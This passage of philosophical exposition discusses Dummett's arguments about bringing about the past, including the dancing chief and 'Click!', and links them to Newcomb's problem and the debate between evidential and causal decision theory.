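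The same three beliefs clash when the event is in the future, but we notice no problem because we readily admit that we can't know many future events independently of our intentions. Dummett thought past and future differ here because we take it for granted that anyone could in principle discover any past event, whatever they intend to do. He called this assumption a prejudice. Most people would sooner give up their belief in the correlation or the power, but he knew of no argument that would persuade someone who preferred to give up the belief in independent knowledge. Such a person could sensibly speak of dancing in order that the men should have been brave. He could even concede that bad news makes him somewhat more likely to fail when he tries to dance, as long as he holds that his intention to dance still makes their bravery more probable than it would otherwise be.

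Fernandes, in *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, gives a reason for dropping the correlation, which is that when people deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for a past outcome they seek. That fits nearly every case we know. But the chief, like the man who says "Click!", built up his record by acting on purpose, so "never" is too strong unless we can point to something improper in his deliberation without assuming that he is wrong.

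A more serious worry is that the chief seems to undermine his own evidence for the correlation. As Dummett says, the chief could have established it only by relying on ordinary reports of what the men did. If he now distrusts the observers, he seems to have no reason to believe the record. The answer has to be that he distrusts only some of the evidence. Reports that reach him while he is still free to dance may mislead him, but he learns of the bribe afterwards and accepts that it happened. He needs a world in which the truth about the hunt reliably comes out, but too late for him to act against it. Such a world is consistent but very odd, because observers who are honest whenever the chief's mind is made up would have to give false reports just when he could exploit what they tell him.

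Kooiman (2024), in *On the coherence of retrocausation*, places a similar condition on backward causation in general. It must be impossible for anyone to know, before the cause and independently of what the agent intends, whether the effect has happened. Kooiman adds that it must also be impossible to signal to a time before the cause whether the cause has taken place. Without this second condition, the chief might learn on the fourth day that he will dance on the sixth, and decide to stay in bed.

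### Must the chief be ignorant?

The *Philosophical Review* printed Samuel Gorovitz's reply, "Leaving the Past Alone", straight after Dummett's paper. According to Hasan (2018), in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*, Gorovitz and later Hanoch Ben-Yami and Jeanne Peijnenburg misread Dummett by taking his defence to work only for an agent who does not know whether the past effect has occurred.

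The text supports Hasan. Dummett does not let the chief make ignorance part of the cause, and by the end of the experiments the chief is dancing despite bad reports. He has to give up knowledge of the men's bravery that is independent of his intention to dance. He may still be confident that they were brave partly because he means to dance, much as a woman may know that she will be at home tonight because she means to stay in. The misreading is natural, though, since before the experiments the chief danced only when he had heard nothing.

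Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, thinks that we can make sense of intentionally bringing about a past event without even Dummett's restriction on what the agent knows. The following example seems to support this view. Suppose a perfectly reliable messenger tells the chief that the men were brave, and that they were brave because he is about to dance. If the chief concludes that the dance is superfluous, he reasons like the Londoner who stays out of the shelter on the grounds that he is going to survive.

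If the chief knows the men were brave and still doesn't dance, one such hunt doesn't undermine the correlation, since the men are sometimes brave without a dance. The correlation is in trouble if he can do this every time. In his 2022 paper, Garrett points out that Black's argument doesn't require knowledge, because a falling tree could prevent the toss just as well as a person who has heard Houdini. That is true of a law without exceptions, which a single falling tree would break. But the chief's correlation allows exceptions, and trees that fall at random would leave it intact. What the chief can know therefore does matter, because only someone who knows the outcome can produce exceptions at will and in any number.

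In *Agents, knowledge and backwards causation* (2017), Garrett called the power to bilk absurd and inferred that no world contains both agents and backward causal chains they can manipulate. Five years later he wrote that he would "rather not concede this", and proposed that the act of prevention causes the earlier event.

### Ben-Yami's impossibility and Roache's wall

Ben-Yami drew a much stronger conclusion from the example of the chief. In *The impossibility of backwards causation* (2007), he uses considerations from discussions of special relativity to argue that Dummett's conditions for rationally believing in backward causation by agents support its impossibility. He also denies that this conclusion can be avoided by imagining observers who cannot interfere, such as Dummett's intelligent trees. Michael Tooley had imagined people watching a golf course through an indestructible wall.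 Balls on the far side rise from the ground, fly to the golfers' clubs and come to rest at their feet. As Roache reports it, Ben-Yami objects that the wall is irrelevant, because causation on the golf course is the same whether or not anyone interferes, and the watchers could bilk if they could get through.

In Roache's version, the wall separates cricketers from golfers, and each group sees the other's world running backwards. Part of the wall collapses, and a sceptic from each side climbs through, still ageing and thinking in his own direction of time. Each wants to prove that causation on the other side really runs forwards in his own direction. They can't both succeed, because each would be proving that the other's ordinary causation was not genuine. Nothing favours one over the other, so Roache concludes that neither can succeed. Saying that earlier events cause the failures wouldn't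 help, because what is earlier for the golfer is later for the cricketer.

Ben-Yami could reply that the story assumes two directions of causation from the start, and that he denies such a world is possible. Even so, Roache has shown that a sceptic isn't entitled to assume he would succeed if he could get through the wall. She sets aside the implications for agency, which are what matter to the chief. Her sceptics can see what has happened and always fail to prevent its cause. If the chief always failed to dance after the men had been cowards, Dummett would tell him that he was only finding out how they had behaved.

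## Dummett's examples and Newcomb's problem

Dancing for six days is hard work, so the chief would have done better to rest for the last two, whether the young men were brave or cowardly. Yet his evidence favours dancing to the end. Decision theorists know this kind of conflict from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 and published it in 1969, in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

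You face two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one containing either $1 million or nothing. You can take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A being who almost always predicts such choices correctly has already predicted yours. It put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know all this before you choose.

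If the being is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. One-boxing does better on average whenever the being is right more than 50.05% of the time. The dominance argument favors taking both boxes, because the million is already in the box or it is not, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes good outcomes most probable, which means taking one box. According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act that you expect to cause the best outcomes, which normally means taking both.

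In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), the *Scientific American* columnist Martin Gardner printed Nozick's comments on more than 650 pages of readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Philosophers lean slightly towards two boxes. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of them chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

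### "Click!" for twopence

Price and Liu turn Dummett's "Click!" into a Newcomb problem by charging him twopence each time he says the word. Suppose that half the envelopes he opens in silence contain a bill for £1, which was 240 pence in 1954, and that none of those he opens after saying "Click!" do. Silence then costs him an average of 120 pence per envelope, and saying "Click!" costs him 2. But whatever a particular envelope holds, he is twopence better off if he keeps quiet.

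| Choice | Million in the box, or no bill in the envelope | Empty box, or a bill in the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Say "Click!" | lose 2 pence | lose 242 pence |
| Keep silent | lose nothing | lose 240 pence |

The correlation need not be perfect. Saying "Click!" is worth twopence on average if the chance of a bill is lower by more than one in 120 when someone says it.

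Price and Liu assume that Dummett would pay, which makes him an evidential decision theorist in modern terms. They imagine him asking his critics the one-boxer's usual question, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The critics would answer that he could have saved his twopence every time. They could add that, by his own admission, he would have found no bill if he had looked first, so he paid for something he already had.

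### What the predictor adds

"Click!" has no known mechanism, and Dummett required that there be no other causal explanation for the missing bills. Newcomb's problem usually comes with one. Nozick suggested that the being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains before predicting. Your brain state yesterday would then help to explain both the prediction and your choice today, without anything running backwards. Nozick framed the problem specifically to exclude backward causation, according to *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?* (2009), although some philosophers think that a perfect predictor would imply a time machine. (Newcomb was interested in both subjects. He was also a co-author of a 1970 paper on time machines that use tachyons, hypothetical particles faster than light.)

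Dummett's 1954 argument doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because the brain scan is the sort of alternative explanation that he excluded. Someone could, without contradiction, pay for "Click!", thinking that the word must somehow affect the post, and still take both boxes from the graduate student.

Dummett came closer to Newcomb's problem in the 1964 paper, where he allowed that, if human beings as well as God could have foreknowledge, a person could act so that someone else should have known of the act and "should have been influenced by this knowledge". Newcomb's problem has the same parts: a later choice, someone's earlier knowledge of it, and an earlier act based on that knowledge. Nozick allowed that the predictor might be God, and *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) treats the problem as an illustration of theological fatalism.

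Dummett said at once that he would not pursue the matter. He also gave the action no downside, so his remark creates no conflict between the dominance argument and the evidence. The reversed memory that Russell and Ayer imagined would depend on the choice itself, whereas a prediction from a brain scan depends only on what came before the choice. If a sudden cramp stopped you from picking up the open box, a being who remembered the future would have known about the cramp, but a being who had scanned your brain might not have.

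Several of Gardner's readers thought that if anyone could build such a predictor, we might have to accept backward causality. Newcomb saw a difficulty with this. Suppose the predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper in the closed box, and you win the million only if the number is prime. How could your choice make a number prime? Nozick answered that your choice would only have to affect which number the predictor wrote. Dummett had made the same kind of reply about the envelope.

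Newcomb's problem also helps show how demanding the chief's position was. In *On Time chez Dummett*, Butterfield (2012) sums up Dummett's condition for coherent backward causation: it must be possible for an agent's present intentions to be as good evidence about the past event as its present traces are. That is why the chief ends up distrusting his observers, whereas a one-boxer needn't distrust anyone. Nozick imagined that the closed box has a transparent back and that someone has been staring into it for a week, and he thought this made no significant difference to the choice. The one-boxer can accept that the observer's view of the money is as good as evidence gets. The observer would cause trouble by calling out what he sees, because you could then take both boxes if he said the closed one was full, take only the closed one if he said it was empty, and prove the predictor wrong either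 way.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, defends one-boxing with Dummett's word "quasi-cause", but uses it for a relation between replicas. In a perfectly symmetrical universe, a man who throws a stone ensures that his double on the other side throws one too, though he does not cause it. If the predictor has already run a fast and accurate computer model of the man, then by taking one box he ensures, in the same sense, that the model took one box, and the model's choice led the predictor to put in the million. Leslie thinks ensuring is as good as causation for getting things done, even when the model is right only 92% of the time. This case differs from "Click!" because Leslie can explain why the man and the model match.

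### Why two-boxers need not be fatalists

The two-boxer argues case by case, as the air-raid fatalist did, but adds the premise that the choice has no influence on which case is actual. That premise is false in the air-raid example, because taking shelter influences whether a person survives. So someone can accept the dominance argument for taking two boxes without accepting it for air raids.

One-boxers prefer the restriction already used against the fatalist, that the act must make no difference to how probable each case is. Either restriction blocks the fatalist's argument, because taking shelter both influences survival and makes it more probable. The two restrictions give different results in Newcomb's problem, where taking one box makes the million more probable but, on the usual story, has no influence on whether it is there.

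Nozick had considered the one-boxers' restriction in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but academics in his position are more likely to have the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career does not affect who his father was.

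The verdict is hard to dispute, but Nozick admitted in a note that the example was not fully satisfactory. The man already prefers the academic life, and this preference seems as good a sign of the gene as the career would be. Once he has taken it into account, he may learn nothing more about the gene from choosing baseball. In that case evidential decision theory would also let him be an academic. Philosophers call this idea the "tickle" defence. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger describes it as the idea that sophisticated people can break the correlation between an act and a state of the world by examining their own beliefs and desires. Other philosophers have used models of deliberation to argue against the defence, but Huttegger argues that it works for an adequate model.

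### Smith and Jones

Dummett himself took up Newcomb's problem in "Causal Loops" (1986). The essay appeared in a book of essays on time that grew out of popular lectures at Oxford in 1985, as Layzer explains in *A Durable Discourse on Time*. Dummett returned to such problems in 1987, in a reply to the philosopher D. H. Mellor. Price and Liu quote the 1986 essay at length and report that he remained committed to one-boxing.

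In one of Dummett's versions of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist has put either £10 in each of two boxes or £1,000 in each. Smith opens both, reasoning that he will get twice as much that way, and finds £20. Jones, who has yet to take his turn, tells him he was a fool. Smith replies that if he had opened only one box, he would have got no more than £10. "Not at all," Jones may answer, because in that case the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each.

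Dummett thought that Smith arguably had the better case by our established ways of judging what would have happened. But this showed only that Smith understood more accurately how people use such sentences, not that Jones would be foolish to open one box and collect £1,000.

Dummett said the same about a version with $1,000 and $10,000. Someone who has taken one box might be entitled to say that he would have got $11,000 by taking both. Dummett called this "only a remark about our use of counterfactual conditionals". Before choosing, the person would be a fool to ignore how probable it was that he would get only $1,000 if he took both. In 1964 Dummett gave the chief much the same advice, to act on plain "if" statements for which the chief has good evidence.

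Dummett found counterfactuals obscure, and their purpose even more so. To decide whether the accused is guilty of murder, a court may have to ask whether the victim would have died anyway. Dummett thought this shows only that we have given counterfactuals a use, and doesn't explain why we did.

Price and Liu think that Dummett dismissed counterfactuals too easily. Part of what we mean by calling an act rational may be that the agent cannot know in advance that he would have done better by doing something else. If so, Dummett cannot set counterfactuals aside as a matter of usage and still talk about rationality as before. They also point out that he used a causal phrase himself when he spoke of an act that will probably "result in" his getting the larger sum.

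*Two-boxing is irrational* gives some support to Dummett's distrust of counterfactuals. Once someone thinks that he will take both boxes, the only aim he can give for preferring them is to get more than he would have got from one. The paper argues that such an aim can justify an act only if it leads to another aim that he can state without a "would", and that here it doesn't. A two-boxer might answer that he has an aim of this second kind, which is to have the $1,000 in the open box. But he would need to explain why that sum should matter so much to someone who expects to lose a million.

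Price and Liu would have preferred Dummett to stay with Jones's retort. The usual objection is that Jones is "backtracking", or reasoning from a different choice to a different past. They reply that he is certainly reasoning back in time, but whether he is reasoning from an effect back to its cause is what is in dispute. This reply works better for the "Click!" example than for the psychologist. If the psychologist relied on Smith's character, Jones's retort would most naturally be true because Smith would have had to be a different sort of man to choose differently.

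### The dilemma

Price and Liu use these papers to raise a problem for causal decision theory that they call "Dummett's Dilemma". It begins with the question of what makes one event a cause of another in a disputed case.

A causal theorist may use a test that has nothing to do with rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. Saying "Click!" fails that test, but it is unclear why someone who wants fewer bills should care. In 1954 Dummett agreed that the word was only a quasi-cause but still thought it rational to say it. Price and Liu ask why he should follow causal decision theory here rather than "Quasi-causal Decision Theory", if the two differ only over the direction of time.

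Alternatively, the theorist may say that A causes B when doing A is a rational way to get B. That explains why causes matter to people who act. But then we can't use causal facts to find out whether saying "Click!" is rational, because we would have to know that before we knew whether it was a cause. And if saying "Click!" is rational, it is a cause, so causal decision theory recommends it too. Price and Liu connect this option with Dummett's 1964 paper, where he dropped the "quasi", but they note that he never stated the dilemma himself.

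They argue that a causal theorist cannot avoid the problem by stipulating that causation works normally in Newcomb's problem. If the stipulation uses a test such as order in time, the theorist must still explain why that test should guide choice.

### How causal theorists can answer

David Lewis favoured taking both boxes, however reliable the predictor was. When one-boxers asked why he wasn't rich, he replied that "riches were reserved for the irrational". On this view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor gives them a better pair of options, and they then take the worse of the two. When the predictor is right, a one-boxer takes $1,000,000 when he could have had $1,001,000, while a two-boxer takes $1,000 when he could have had nothing. Lewis accused evidential theorists of "managing the news" about matters they do not control.

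His reply depends on what the one-boxer would have got by taking both, so in a case like "Click!" it assumes what Dummett's defender denies. It is stronger for the ordinary predictor, because there we could test whether the money depends on the choice without first deciding which choice is rational. Suppose that, after the predictor has made its prediction, someone unexpectedly forces people to take one box or two at random. If the prediction came from a brain scan, the presence of the million should correlate with what they were about to choose, not with what they were made to take. That would be good evidence that taking a box does not itself affect the money, and the causal theorist would no longer be relying on a mere rule about time. Price and Liu could accept this result and still ask why it matters to people who are not forced, since those who choose one box still end up richer.

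Price and Liu concede a class of cases to the causal theorist. In the smoking-gene story, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers who quit to lower their chance of cancer are as likely to have the gene as other smokers, so they are as likely to get cancer, and they lose the pleasure of smoking. Nobody does better by quitting for this reason, and we can work that out without settling any dispute about causes. Price and Liu's evidential theorist therefore keeps smoking. She insists on one-boxing only where both sides agree that people who do it will end up richer.

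Price and Liu's last argument uses Lewis's own view of chance against him. Lewis agreed that if a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin is about to land tails, we should expect tails, even though the chance of heads is one half. Someone who accepted an even bet on heads because the coin was fair would be a fool, and Price and Liu think the two-boxer is like him. But unlike the man who bets on heads, who ignores the evidence, a two-boxer can accept all of it and fully expect to find the closed box empty. He denies only that he should choose an act for the news it brings. Price and Liu try to remove this difference by treating degrees of belief as dispositions to act, but a causal theorist who keeps belief and choice apart need not accept this.

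Other philosophers have considered agents who receive information from the future. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) uses Newcomb problems to argue that causation, like chance on Lewis's account, is partly subjective. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) discuss Price together with Nikk Effingham. Effingham imagines that his future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. The past cannot change, so war looks likely. But if his friends trick him into believing there has been a war, poison him with polonium and send him back in time, the report will have been false and everyone else will live. Effingham thinks this plan would be rational.

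The friends are in much the same position as the chief when, after a bad report, he dances in the hope that the observers were lying. Unlike him, they can explain how their actions would make the report false. Effingham concludes that in time-travel cases even a causal decision theorist should choose as an evidential decision theorist would, perhaps for causal reasons. Price goes further and takes such cases to undermine causal decision theory.

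Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that two-boxing remains coherent in all of these cases. One-boxers can ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, and two-boxers can ask one-boxers why they aren't $1,000 richer, but neither question gives the other side a reason it would recognise. They conclude that a person can look absurd in a Newcomb problem and still be rational.

### Was Dummett first?

Price and Liu come closest to calling Dummett a precursor, though they do not use the word. They say that his "Click!" example is easy to transform into a Newcomb problem and that he got close to the points they want to make, but they do not say that he discovered the problem. "Click!" appeared six years before Newcomb devised the problem, but it lacks the charge that creates the conflict. Dummett's 1964 remark about foreknowledge came after Newcomb devised the problem but before Nozick's essay.

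There is also no sign that Dummett influenced Nozick. Nozick cited decision theorists such as Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey in his notes of 1969, but he did not cite Dummett there or mention him in his comments of 1974. The omission is striking because Nozick raised influence backwards in time in one of the 1969 notes, five years after Dummett had published a defence of acting on it. Nozick wrote that he would not consider such influence, though it might be the only basis for rejecting the dominance argument in some cases.

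Price and Liu do not discuss Flew, so reading him as a two-boxer is an inference. His complaint that Dummett confused causal conditions with material implication does sound like a causal theorist's. But to be a two-boxer, he would also have to hold that only causal conditions give a person reason to act. Dummett's own position in 1954 shows that ruling out causes that come after their effects would not be enough.
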